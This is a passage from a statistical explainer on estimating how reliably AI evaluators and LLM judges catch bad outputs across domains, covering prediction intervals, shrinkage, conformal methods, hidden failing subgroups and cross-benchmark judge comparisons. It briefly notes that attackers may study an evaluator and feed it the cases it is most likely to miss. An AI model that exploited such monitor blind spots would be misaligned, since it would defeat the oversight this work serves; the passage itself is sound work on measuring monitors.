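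Using $k-2$ is a convention. Higgins and colleagues call it a compromise, which works with as few as three studies. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, see no convincing theoretical basis for it and note that software packages differ. The R package metafor uses the normal distribution by default. Cochrane currently recommends $k-1$, which makes the prediction interval identical to the confidence interval when the estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero. For the eight domains, the lower limit is 46% with the normal distribution, 35% with $k-1$ and 33% with $k-2$, so comparing two published intervals requires knowing which convention each one uses.

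The interval is for the true catch rate in the new domain. Results from small pilot tests there will vary more widely, because they also include sampling noise. To check whether a pilot result is surprising, testers should add its sampling variance $v$ under the square root.

### What more testing can narrow

Suppose every domain has the same sampling variance $v$. The squared standard error of the pooled mean is then $(\tau^2 + v)/k$, and the variance behind the prediction interval is

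$$\tau^2 + \frac{\tau^2 + v}{k}$$

Testing more cases in each domain reduces only $v$. In the example, if $\tau^2$ were 1.15, an unlimited number of cases would reduce the standard error only from 0.389 to 0.379, because the eight domains would still be a small sample. The confidence and prediction intervals would hardly change.

Testing more domains shrinks the second term but not the first. With 80 domains and the same $\tau^2$, the prediction interval would still run from about 49% to 99%. A team can narrow it further only by making the evaluator more consistent across domains, or by identifying what the weak domains have in common and making separate predictions for each kind of domain.

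Extra cases do help indirectly by improving the estimate of $\tau^2$. When sampling noise is large compared with the real differences between domains, this estimate is erratic and often zero. A zero estimate makes the prediction interval little wider than the confidence interval, however much the domains differ.

### The chance of missing a requirement

A range from 33% to 99% does not tell a developer how likely a bad result is. If the deployment requires a catch rate of at least 80%, the useful figure is the share of comparable domains in which the evaluator would fall short. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose reporting such shares alongside the interval. Their method takes the $t$ distribution behind the prediction interval and measures the area beyond the threshold $c$:

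$$P(\theta_{new} < c) = F_t\left(\frac{c - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE^2}}\right)$$

Here $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution function of the $t$ distribution. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so the fraction in brackets is −0.62 and the chance of a catch rate below 80% is about 28%. Siemens and colleagues use $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which also gives 28% to the nearest percentage point.

Only one of the eight tested domains, or 12.5%, had a catch rate below 80%. The prediction is higher partly because it allows for the small number of domains tested. The rest of the difference comes from assuming that the logits follow a normal curve. A curve wide enough to include a domain at 55% also implies a fair number of domains in the 60s and 70s, where this evaluator had no results.

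One worked example in the paper pools 22 trials of exercise programmes for heart failure. The average improvement on a quality-of-life questionnaire was 7.4 points, and patients would notice a change of 5. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a worsening of 5. Siemens and colleagues calculated that 65% of comparable trials would show a worthwhile benefit and 2.6% a worthwhile harm. They then repeated the calculation with $\tau^2$ at each end of its own confidence interval. The share with a benefit ranged only from 61% to 74%, but the share with a harm ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%.

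The same check on the eight domains uses the interval for $\tau^2$ from about 0.3 to 3.1.

| Required catch rate | Chance of falling short, $\tau^2$ = 0.3 | $\tau^2$ = 1.15 | $\tau^2$ = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 80% | 15% | 28% | 36% |
| 50% | under 1% | 6% | 15% |

The chance of a catch rate below 90% barely changes, because 90% is close to the centre of the distribution, but the chance of one below 50% varies by a factor of more than 20. Severe failure matters most to an overseer, and eight domains provide very little information about how rare it is. A developer who reports "6%" should also report the range, from under 1% to 15%.

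Siemens and colleagues also advise choosing the threshold before running the analysis. A team that sees the results first could choose a 75% requirement because the results looked bad against 80%.

### When the new domain is not like the others

The exchangeability assumption must now cover the new domain as well as the tested ones. Formally, shuffling the domain labels must not change the joint distribution of the true values. If testers have reason to expect a lower catch rate in the new domain than in the others, the interval is probably too optimistic.

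Such reasons are common in deployment. The new domain may involve a language the evaluator handles poorly, or transcripts ten times longer than any in the tests. Attackers may study the evaluator and send it the cases it is most likely to miss, which nobody did in the test domains. The developer may also have changed the evaluator's model or prompt since the tests, in which case the old results are for a different evaluator.

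Adding transcript length to the model as an explanatory variable helps only if the tests included some long transcripts. If they didn't, the model has to extrapolate, and no formula for the interval accounts for the risk that the trend changes at longer lengths.

A flaw shared by all the tests is harder to spot. Higgins and colleagues write the value that a study measures as the sum of a true effect and a bias:

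$$\theta_i = \phi_i + \beta_i$$

The usual prediction interval is for $\theta$, which includes bias, but the person deploying the evaluator cares about $\phi$. If testers planted the faults in every domain, and planted faults are easier to catch than natural ones, every $\beta_i$ is positive and the interval is too high. If the gold labels were made carelessly in some domains and carefully in others, the biases vary, which inflates $\tau^2$ and makes the interval too wide. Test data alone cannot separate these biases from real differences. Anthropic's command classifier, which missed a larger share of real dangerous actions than of synthetic ones, shows why an interval built only from synthetic domains would be a doubtful guide to real use.

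### Intervals around a single score

Researchers have also built prediction intervals that estimate how far an LLM judge's score on a single item may be from the score a person would give. The intervals come from conformal prediction, which does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to judges that rate texts from 1 to 5. The simplest version of the method uses $n$ items that people have already scored. The user sorts the judge's absolute errors on these items from smallest to largest and picks the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept. With 800 items and $\alpha$ = 10%, that is the 721st smallest error. Adding and subtracting this amount from the judge's score on a new item gives an interval that contains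 the human score at least 90% of the time, as long as the new item is exchangeable with the 800.

Sheng and colleagues compared nine versions of the method on summaries and reasoning tasks, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, one version gave intervals 0.69 points wide for the factual consistency of summaries and 2.62 points wide for their coherence, with coverage close to 90% for both. Results were worse on reasoning datasets with only about 200 items each. On one, coverage ranged from 69% to 99% across versions, and the version with 99% coverage had intervals 3.91 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points.

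A conformal interval can help decide which items to send to a person, but it does not predict an evaluator's error rate in a new domain, because its guarantee holds only on average, over items from the same source as the calibration set. Ten thousand scored chat responses all come from one domain, so they cannot be used to estimate how much reliability differs between domains.

Using several judges does not remove this limitation. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the interval endpoints from three LLM judges, giving more weight to judges with a better record, and then recalibrates the result on a separate 10% of the data. Its proof of coverage still assumes that calibration and test items come from the same distribution. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which covers judges that pick the better of several responses, recommends calibration data from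 the target domain and warns that its guarantees may loosen when the topic or prompt changes.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, this kept coverage closer to the target than the standard method did when the subject changed. However, the weights can only correct for differences that show up in the prompts, so they will not reflect an evaluator's failures in a new domain that have other causes.

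### How often the intervals are right

Simulations can test the Higgins formula, because the researcher chooses the true distribution and can check whether the interval contains a new value drawn from it. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, generated 10,000 meta-analyses for each combination of settings. They varied the number of studies, the balance of study sizes, and the ratio of $\tau^2$ to the sampling variance. Nominal coverage was 95%. With studies of equal size, actual coverage was as follows.

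| Ratio of $\tau^2$ to sampling variance | 3 studies | 5 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

With three studies, the multiplier is 12.7 and the intervals are so wide that they contain almost any value. With five or more studies, coverage is right when the real differences between studies are much larger than the noise. When the two are similar in size, coverage is slightly worse with ten studies than with five, because the multiplier has fallen while the estimate of $\tau^2$ is still poor. Unequal study sizes made coverage worse. With a ratio of 0.5 and one study ten times the size of the others, coverage was about 85% for both seven and ten studies. Partlett and Riley conclude that the formula is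 sound only with at least five studies of similar size and fairly large real differences between them.

Unlike medical reviewers, testers of AI evaluators can often meet those conditions by using the same large number of bad outputs in every domain. At a catch rate near 90%, the sampling variance is about $1/(0.09n)$ for $n$ bad outputs. For $\tau^2$ to be 10 times the sampling variance, a team needs about 100 bad outputs per domain if $\tau$ is 1.07, as in the example, and about 440 if $\tau$ is 0.5. Synthetic cases make these numbers practical, but tests that depend on real dangerous actions will usually have far fewer bad outputs.

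Intervals with correct coverage on average can still vary widely in how much each one covers. Mátrai and colleagues simulated 3,024 scenarios, with 3 to 100 studies, and calculated what share of the true distribution each interval covered. In one scenario with five studies and an $I^2$ of 71%, a bootstrap method had average coverage close to 95%, but hardly any of its intervals covered close to 95% of the distribution. About 60% covered more than 99%, and the average came down to 95% only because a few covered between 20% and 60%.

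The Higgins formula had a similar problem in a scenario with smaller differences between studies ($I^2$ of 33%). Even with 30 studies, a distinct group of its intervals covered only about 40% of the distribution. These were mostly intervals where $\tau^2$ was estimated as zero.

Average coverage fairly describes how often results will fall outside the interval when developers each consult one about a single new domain. A company that relies on a single interval for fifty new domains takes a greater risk, because if it happens to have one of the narrow intervals, many of the fifty will fall outside it. Mátrai and colleagues mention tolerance intervals as an alternative for such cases. A tolerance interval contains at least a chosen share of the distribution, say 90%, with a chosen level of confidence, and is therefore wider.

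### When reliability does not follow a normal curve

An outlier such as the eighth domain casts doubt on the assumption that true effects are normally distributed. Mátrai and colleagues repeated their simulations with skewed, two-peaked and flat distributions of true effects. Average coverage was about the same for the skewed and two-peaked distributions as for the normal one, and higher for the flat one.

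That is reassuring about how often the interval misses, but not about where the misses fall. When the distribution has a long lower tail, a symmetric interval tends to miss at the bottom, which is the dangerous end for a catch rate. An interval can also miss a whole group of weak domains that the tests never sampled. If an evaluator fails in one domain in ten, a random sample of eight domains will include no failures 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). In the worked example, leaving out the eighth domain would raise the lower limit from 33% to about 79%.

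Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval without assuming any shape for the distribution, since it guarantees that at least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. Higgins and colleagues call the resulting intervals impractically wide. For the eight domains, the interval would be about 6% to 99.9%, even if the estimated centre and spread were exactly right.

### Carrying the uncertainty in tau-squared forward

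The main weakness of the Higgins formula, which newer methods address, is that it uses a single estimate of $\tau^2$ and accounts for the error in that estimate only through the $t$ distribution. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that this approach works only when there are many studies and they differ a lot. Their bootstrap method, the one used in Mátrai and colleagues' five-study scenario, draws thousands of plausible values of $\tau^2$ and simulates a new effect from each. The middle 95% of the simulated effects is the prediction interval.

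*Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part II* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) also draws many values of $\tau^2$, but allows the interval to be lopsided. For each study, it calculates a p-value for every possible value of the centre $\mu$, then adds the p-values across studies, as Edgington proposed in 1972. The sums give a distribution for $\mu$ that keeps any skew in the data. The program then draws a $\tau^2$, a $\mu$ given that $\tau^2$, and a new effect, and repeats this 100,000 times.

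Kronthaler and Held tested the method with 3 to 50 studies, normal and left-skewed effects, and up to two studies ten times larger than the rest. Its intervals usually had close to 95% coverage with more than three studies, about the same as the bootstrap. The Higgins intervals had too little coverage with 5 to 50 studies when $I^2$ was 30% or 60%, but did well with five or more studies when $I^2$ was 90%. A version of Edgington's method that kept $\tau^2$ fixed often had coverage below 80% with three studies, so most of the improvement comes from allowing for uncertainty in $\tau^2$.

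The choice of method can change the conclusion. Kronthaler and Held reanalysed seven trials of steroids for COVID-19, where the estimate of $\tau^2$ was 0.03 but its confidence interval reached 2.13. The Higgins method produced an interval 1.18 wide on the log-odds scale and a 9% chance that steroids would not reduce deaths in a new setting. The bootstrap method produced a width of 1.73 and a 13% chance, and the Edgington method a width of 2.70 and a 26% chance. A developer with seven domains and a noisy estimate of $\tau^2$ should expect similar differences between methods in the calculated chance of missing a requirement.

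*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) presents another variant of the prediction interval. In simulations with 4 to 20 studies, its coverage was generally equal to or higher than the bootstrap's, and its intervals were slightly wider. Noma and Schwarzer caution that it may be less accurate for rare events because it treats sampling variances as known.

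### How many domains are enough

Recommendations for the minimum number of studies for a prediction interval range from 3 to 30. Nagashima and colleagues consider their bootstrap valid with three, and Cochrane's handbook encourages prediction intervals from five. Siemens and colleagues think five may be enough for a narrow question with large, similar studies, but prefer at least ten for a broad one. Mátrai and colleagues advise against publishing an interval from fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if $I^2$ is below 50%, because they want each individual interval to be dependable and not only the average.

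The lower limit is usually the one that matters for an AI evaluator. The next table varies only the number of domains, keeps the centre at 89% and the estimate of $\tau$ at 1.07, and leaves out sampling noise.

| Domains tested | Lower limit of the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | close to 0% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 15 | 43% |
| 30 | 46% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

Most of the gain from testing more domains comes by the tenth. After 15, the lower limit of the prediction interval stays low almost entirely because the domains really do differ, so adding more will not raise it much. Five well-tested domains are therefore a bare minimum, and ten to fifteen is a sensible target. Most published tests of AI evaluators cover fewer than ten, so their prediction intervals are rough guides at best.

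With fewer domains, a Bayesian analysis can help by adding outside information about $\tau$. Before seeing the new data, the analyst states a prior distribution for how much such evaluators usually vary across domains. Software then draws many combinations of $\mu$ and $\tau$ that fit both the prior and the results, and simulates a new domain from each. The share of simulated domains below 80% is the estimated chance of missing that requirement.

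Suppose an evaluator has been tested in only three domains, where it caught 190, 180 and 170 of 200 bad outputs. The Higgins interval runs from below 1% to above 99.9%, which is too wide to be useful. A half-normal prior on $\tau$ with scale 0.5, which puts 95% probability on $\tau$ being below 1, gives an interval from roughly 70% to 98%. Doubling the scale, so that $\tau$ could plausibly be as high as 2, gives roughly 55% to 99%. Both intervals are usable, but the 15-point difference between their lower limits comes entirely from the prior.

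The choice of prior matters less with more data, but it still has an effect. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 psychological studies with several supposedly uninformative priors. The prediction interval for the effect ran from −0.12 to 0.84 with one prior and from −0.01 to 0.73 with another. Noma and Schwarzer note that vague priors can give unsatisfactory coverage when there are few studies, so a vague prior is not a safe default.

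Partlett and Riley suggest basing the prior on the values of $\tau^2$ found in earlier meta-analyses, which medical researchers can take from Cochrane's large database of reviews. Nothing of that size exists for AI evaluators, but a team that has tested a dozen earlier evaluators on the same domains could estimate $\tau$ for each and base the prior on those estimates. This assumes that the new evaluator's reliability varies across domains about as much as theirs did, so a team with reason to doubt that should use a wider prior.

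## How a pooled analysis can still hide a failing domain

Testers can carry out a random-effects analysis correctly and still miss a domain, or a recognisable group of cases within one, where the evaluator is less reliable than the deployment requires. They can also reject a sound evaluator because of one unlucky result.

### A failing domain that nobody tested

The evaluator in the eight-domain example caught 85% to 95% of bad outputs in seven domains and 55% in the eighth. If testers had stopped after those seven, the DerSimonian–Laird method would have given a centre of 2.33 on the logit scale (91%) and a $\tau^2$ of 0.12. The 95% prediction interval would have been 79% to 97%. Under that model, only about one new domain in 700 would have a catch rate of 55% or lower.

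A bound that assumes no particular curve is much less reassuring. If a share $q$ of comparable domains fail, the probability that seven chosen at random include no failing domain is $(1-q)^7$. This probability is 5% when $q$ is 35%, so seven good results cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that a third of all such domains fail. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 domains without a failure, and 5% takes 59.

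Few teams can test 59 domains, but they can choose domains where the evaluator is more likely to fail. They might list the ways in which deployment cases differ, such as language, transcript length and whether anyone is trying to fool the evaluator, and test at least one domain at the difficult end of each. The pooled mean will probably be lower than the evaluator's reliability in typical domains, but the sample is more likely to include a failing one.

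### How partial pooling can erase a bad result

Testing the failing domain does not guarantee that it will show up in the published estimates. Partial pooling moves each domain's observed logit $y_i$ part of the way to the pooled mean:

$$\hat\theta_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,y_i + \lambda_i\,\mu$$

The error of this estimate has two sources. Sampling noise contributes $(1-\lambda_i)^2 v_i$ to the expected squared error, and the domain's real distance from the centre contributes $\lambda_i^2\tau^2$ on average. The sum is smallest when

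$$\lambda_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Statisticians call this movement shrinkage, and it is largest in domains with few cases, where $v_i$ is large.

Suppose the testers had only 20 bad outputs in the eighth domain, and the evaluator caught 11 of them. The observed logit is 0.20 and its variance is 0.202. With $\mu$ = 2.33 and $\tau^2$ = 0.12 from the other seven domains, $\lambda$ is 0.62. The shrunken logit is 0.38 × 0.20 + 0.62 × 2.33, or about 1.5, which converts to a catch rate of 82%. A domain measured at 55% would therefore appear to meet an 80% requirement.

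Bad luck is a poor explanation for the low result, because an evaluator with a true catch rate of 82% would catch 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 200 attempts. The formula still gives 82% because a domain so far from the other seven is even less likely under a normal curve with $\tau^2$ = 0.12. Shrinkage reduces the average squared error over all domains, but it can make the estimate for an exceptional domain much worse.

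Refitting the model to all eight domains helps somewhat. It raises $\tau^2$ to 0.30 and lowers the eighth domain's estimate to 73%, still 18 points above the raw result. Collecting more cases also helps, as the next table shows. The table keeps $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ at their seven-domain values and gives 95% intervals by Wilson's method.

| Domain | Caught | Raw catch rate (interval) | Shrunken estimate |
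|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 of 200 | 95% (91 to 97) | 93% |
| 7 | 170 of 200 | 85% (79 to 89) | 87% |
| 8, large test | 110 of 200 | 55% (48 to 62) | 62% |
| 8, small test | 11 of 20 | 55% (34 to 74) | 82% |

Anyone who publishes shrunken estimates should also publish the raw ones. The two are close for the first and seventh domains. For the small test of the eighth, the shrunken estimate lies well outside the raw interval, which suggests that this domain may not belong with the others. The sensible response is to collect more cases there and base plans on the raw result until then.

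### One broken domain among similar ones

A normal curve fits these eight results badly. It gives a 28% chance that the evaluator's catch rate in a new domain would fall below 80%. About two-thirds of that chance comes from rates between 60% and 80%, but none of the eight results fell in that range.

A mixture model instead supposes that there are two kinds of domain:

$$\theta_i \sim w_1 N(\mu_1,\tau_1^2) + w_2 N(\mu_2,\tau_2^2)$$

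If seven-eighths of domains resemble the first seven and one-eighth resemble the eighth, the chance that a domain falls below 80% is about 13%, and nearly all of it comes from domains near 55%. Under this account, the developer should find out what makes the evaluator fail in domains like the eighth, whereas the normal curve implies that reliability varies across domains generally. But the one-eighth weight is based on a single domain, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%.

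Another option is a heavy-tailed distribution, usually Student's $t$, which allows for occasional extreme values and reduces their influence on the pooled mean. This is useful when an outlier is probably a faulty study, but for an overseer the outlier may be the domain that matters most.

The evidence that these models improve predictions is weak when studies are few. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on simulated meta-analyses of 14 or 26 studies. Most models had similar errors in the estimated mean. The most flexible models, which use a Dirichlet process to estimate the number of groups from the data, did best when the true effects formed two clearly separate groups. But with five studies and a moderate spread, none of the Dirichlet process models could be fitted reliably. The paper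 recommends starting with the normal model and using the others as sensitivity checks.

*The impact of using different random-effects models in meta-analysis* (Panagiotopoulou, Behboodi and colleagues, 2026) fitted seven models to 58 studies of IQ in children born very preterm. All seven gave nearly the same mean difference and the same between-study variance. The prediction interval ran from −1.65 to −0.15 standard deviations with a normal distribution and was narrower, from −1.48 to −0.27, with a heavy-tailed $t$ distribution. The results for outliers also differed. One test found none, one mixture model identified two studies (with probabilities of 85% and 18%), and another model gave ten studies less influence.

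Jackson and White expect prediction intervals to be more sensitive to the normality assumption than any other result of a meta-analysis. They add that nobody can test the assumption for a study that has not happened yet. With eight domains, checking how much the analysis depends on each domain is therefore more useful than fitting an elaborate distribution.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

In a leave-one-domain-out check, testers fit the model to all domains but one, predict the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution* lists such case-deletion checks among the established ways of finding outliers.

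In the eight-domain example, leaving out the failing domain gives a prediction interval of 79% to 97% for its catch rate. Its measured rate of 55% is 5.2 standard errors below the prediction, after allowing for sampling noise. The p-value is about 0.004, or 0.03 after multiplying by eight to correct for checking eight domains. Leaving out the best domain instead gives an interval of 28% to 99%, which contains that domain's measured rate of 95%.

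The eighth domain looks far less unusual if it stays in the analysis. Including it raises $\tau^2$ from 0.12 to 1.15, and against that wider spread it is only 1.7 standard deviations from the centre. An outlier can be partly hidden by the spread it adds, so testers should not judge outliers from the full analysis alone. Gumedze and Jackson (2011), in *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers*, offer a more formal test. It checks whether a study needs extra variance of its own, and uses simulated datasets to allow for the number of studies checked.

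### Explaining the weak domains with meta-regression

Once testers have found a weak domain, they will want to know which others are likely to resemble it. Meta-regression adds a measured feature $x_i$, such as transcript length, to the random-effects model:

$$\theta_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau_{res}^2)$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the change in the true logit per unit of the feature, and $\tau_{res}^2$ is the between-domain variance that the feature doesn't explain. Partial pooling moves each domain's estimate toward the prediction for domains with the same feature value, so a weak domain's estimate is no longer pulled toward those of strong domains of a different kind.

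Suppose the eighth domain was the only one with long transcripts. Setting $x$ to 1 there and 0 elsewhere gives $\beta_1$ = −2.13 and cuts the unexplained variance from 1.15 to 0.12, so transcript length seems to explain 89% of the variance between domains. But anything else unique to the eighth domain, such as its language or the person who labelled it, would produce exactly the same fit. Testers can separate these explanations only by adding domains, including some with long transcripts in a familiar language and some with short transcripts in an unfamiliar one.

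In the study of preterm children, meta-regressions on birth year, gestational age, type of IQ test and study quality left most of the variation unexplained, even with 58 studies. Higgins and colleagues also warn that choosing features is difficult in both practice and theory. With eight domains and a dozen candidate features, at least one feature will probably fit well by chance, so testers should choose one or two before looking at the results.

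### Failures inside a domain

Every method so far takes the domain boundaries as given. Suppose 10% of the cases in each of eight domains are in a language the evaluator handles badly. It catches 50% of bad outputs in that language and 95% in the others, so it catches 90.5% in every domain. The between-domain variance is zero and every domain looks good, yet the evaluator misses half the bad outputs for users of that language. Dividing the same cases by language would have exposed the failure.

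Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) give a real example of how much the divisions matter in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They asked an open-weight judge to pick the better of two answers in 485 tasks, showing each pair in both orders. With a strict prompt, the judge agreed with the benchmark's label in 773 of 970 verdicts (80%), enough to pass the overall requirement. On tasks that test precise instruction-following, it agreed in only 58 of 154 (38%), compared with 88% in the other five subsets combined. Ties counted as failures, which helps explain how agreement on those tasks could be below 50%.

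A judge's reliability can also depend on who wrote the work it is judging. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether an LLM judge could replace a human grader. Over the whole validation set, the judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the human average. Measured against an expert's marks, the judge passed the replacement test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by LLMs. The combined result would have misled a developer who planned to use the judge on LLM output.

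Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. The untreated patients were in the most danger, but 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

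Another model in the study caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and about a third of the misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups, and all three would work for AI evaluators:

- An expert can list the important subgroups beforehand and label the test cases accordingly. This finds only groups that the expert thought of.
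- A reviewer can read the errors and look for patterns, which is how the chest-drain problem came to light. Rare groups are easy to miss because they produce few errors.
- Software can cluster the cases and compare error rates between clusters. On the chest X-rays, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. On a second dataset the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

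Later research has tried to improve the automatic approach. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering on a model's internal features may not separate the cases that matter, because training encourages a network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the task, such as how a machine took the image. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes failing groups in terms of human-readable concepts. It distinguishes groups where the model misidentifies a concept from groups where it identifies each concept correctly but the combination is rare. There is no standard way to compare these methods because, as *HiBug2* (2025) notes, nobody has a correct list of failing groups to check them against.

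Testers also run out of cases as they divide them more finely. Five yes-or-no features define 32 groups, so 200 bad outputs leave about six per group. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by examining one feature at a time and excluding very small groups from the worst-group calculation. Their system predicts missing labels, such as a patient's age group or the image quality, from the image itself. Using these predictions in training raised worst-group accuracy in most of their comparisons, but lowered it from 77.7% to 74.5% in one. Excluding small groups makes the estimates more stable, but it can also hide serious failures in rare groups.

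### When the worst domain is only unlucky

The more domains and subgroups testers examine, the worse the lowest result will look. Suppose an evaluator's true catch rate is 85% in each of eight domains and the testers use 40 bad outputs per domain. The lowest measured rate will be about 77% on average. There is a 69% chance that at least one domain will measure below 80%, so a rule requiring every measured rate to reach 80% would usually reject an evaluator whose true rate meets it in every domain. With 400 bad outputs per domain, the chance falls to about 2%.

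The simplest remedy is to test the lowest domain again with new cases. The new result is free of the bias that came from singling out the domain for its low first result. Shrinkage also works well here. If the spread among the eight estimates is no larger than noise would produce, the estimated $\tau^2$ is zero and they all move to the pooled mean, which is correct in this case.

Faulty test items can also make an evaluator look unreliable in one domain. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked an LLM and native speakers of eleven languages to check answers to mathematics problems for a particular reasoning error. The LLM reported the error 1.81 times as often as the human reviewers. The ratio was 4.18 in one round of two problems and 1.17 outside that round. The round's Bengali and Chinese translations had omitted an essential clause, so the reference answers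 no longer matched the questions. Testers should read the cases behind a poor result in a domain before blaming the evaluator.

### Lower bounds for every domain

A one-sided 95% lower bound has a 5% chance of being higher than the true rate. With eight independent domains, the chance that at least one bound is too high is 34% ($1-0.95^8$). Simultaneous bounds keep that overall chance at or below 5%. The Bonferroni method does this by giving each domain an error rate of 5%/8, or 0.625%, which increases the multiplier on the standard error from 1.64 to 2.50.

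In the eight-domain example, the seventh domain had a measured catch rate of 85%. Its lower bound is 80.4% when calculated on its own and 77.6% when calculated as one of eight simultaneous bounds, so it meets an 80% requirement only in the first case. The eighth domain's bounds are 49% and 46%, so it fails the requirement either way.

Testers need the stricter bounds only if they will approve some domains and reject others, because each failing domain is then another chance to wrongly approve one. If they will approve either all the domains or none, a wrong approval requires a failing domain to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

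Showing that every domain meets a requirement takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 85% in all eight domains and the requirement is 80%, testers need about 720 bad outputs per domain for an 80% chance that all eight lower bounds exceed the requirement. Higgins and colleagues report that tests of whether every study exceeds a threshold have low power in typical meta-analyses. Failing such a test therefore often means that there were too few cases, not that the evaluator is bad.

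When an evaluator misses nothing at all, testers can use the rule of three. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an evaluator misses nothing in 300 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. Usami and colleagues applied the exact formula to a different error, in which the evaluator prefers one of two identical answers. Their upper bounds were 2.9% after no errors in 102 cases and 0.6% after none in 485.

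The bound applies only to cases like those tested. If testers spread 300 cases evenly over eight domains and found no misses, the bound for each domain alone would be about 8%. Near-duplicate cases weaken the bound further, since 300 versions of ten attacks provide much less information than 300 different attacks.

### Reporting the worst domain or the pooled result

Overseers have a strong reason to want the worst domain reported. A developer who knows that the evaluator catches 55% in one domain can send that domain's cases to people and use the evaluator in the other seven. The developer could not tell from an average which domain's cases to send. Reporting the worst domain also requires fewer assumptions, because nobody has to decide what curve the domains follow.

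The worst tested result is a poor forecast for an untested domain. If nine domains are exchangeable and testers have measured eight, the ninth has a one-in-nine chance of having the lowest true rate. A prediction interval depends on the normal curve, but it does estimate how far the ninth domain's rate might fall below the others.

Developers can also manipulate both kinds of report. If the true rate is 85% in every domain and each domain has 40 cases, the lowest result averages 77% in a test of eight domains and 73% in a test of thirty. Judging developers on the raw minimum therefore encourages them to test fewer domains, while judging them on the pooled mean encourages them to add easy ones. Fixing the list of domains and the number of cases before testing prevents both, and using confidence bounds instead of raw minimums avoids penalising developers for unlucky small samples.

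## Benchmark tests of AI judges in several domains

Several research groups have tested the same AI judges on more than one benchmark. Reliability usually differs a lot between benchmarks, but only part of the difference comes from the judges. One benchmark may have harder cases than another, less trustworthy gold labels or a different share of bad outputs.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

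Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared two responses at a time on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct, on subjects that include mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one good response and one rejected one. The table gives kappa for some of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

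| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
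| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |
| Range, all 21 judges | 0.376 to 0.511 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Eleven of the judges moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 20th. Norman and colleagues write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on every benchmark, but in their table Claude Opus 4.6 is fourth on RewardBench, only 0.001 behind third place.

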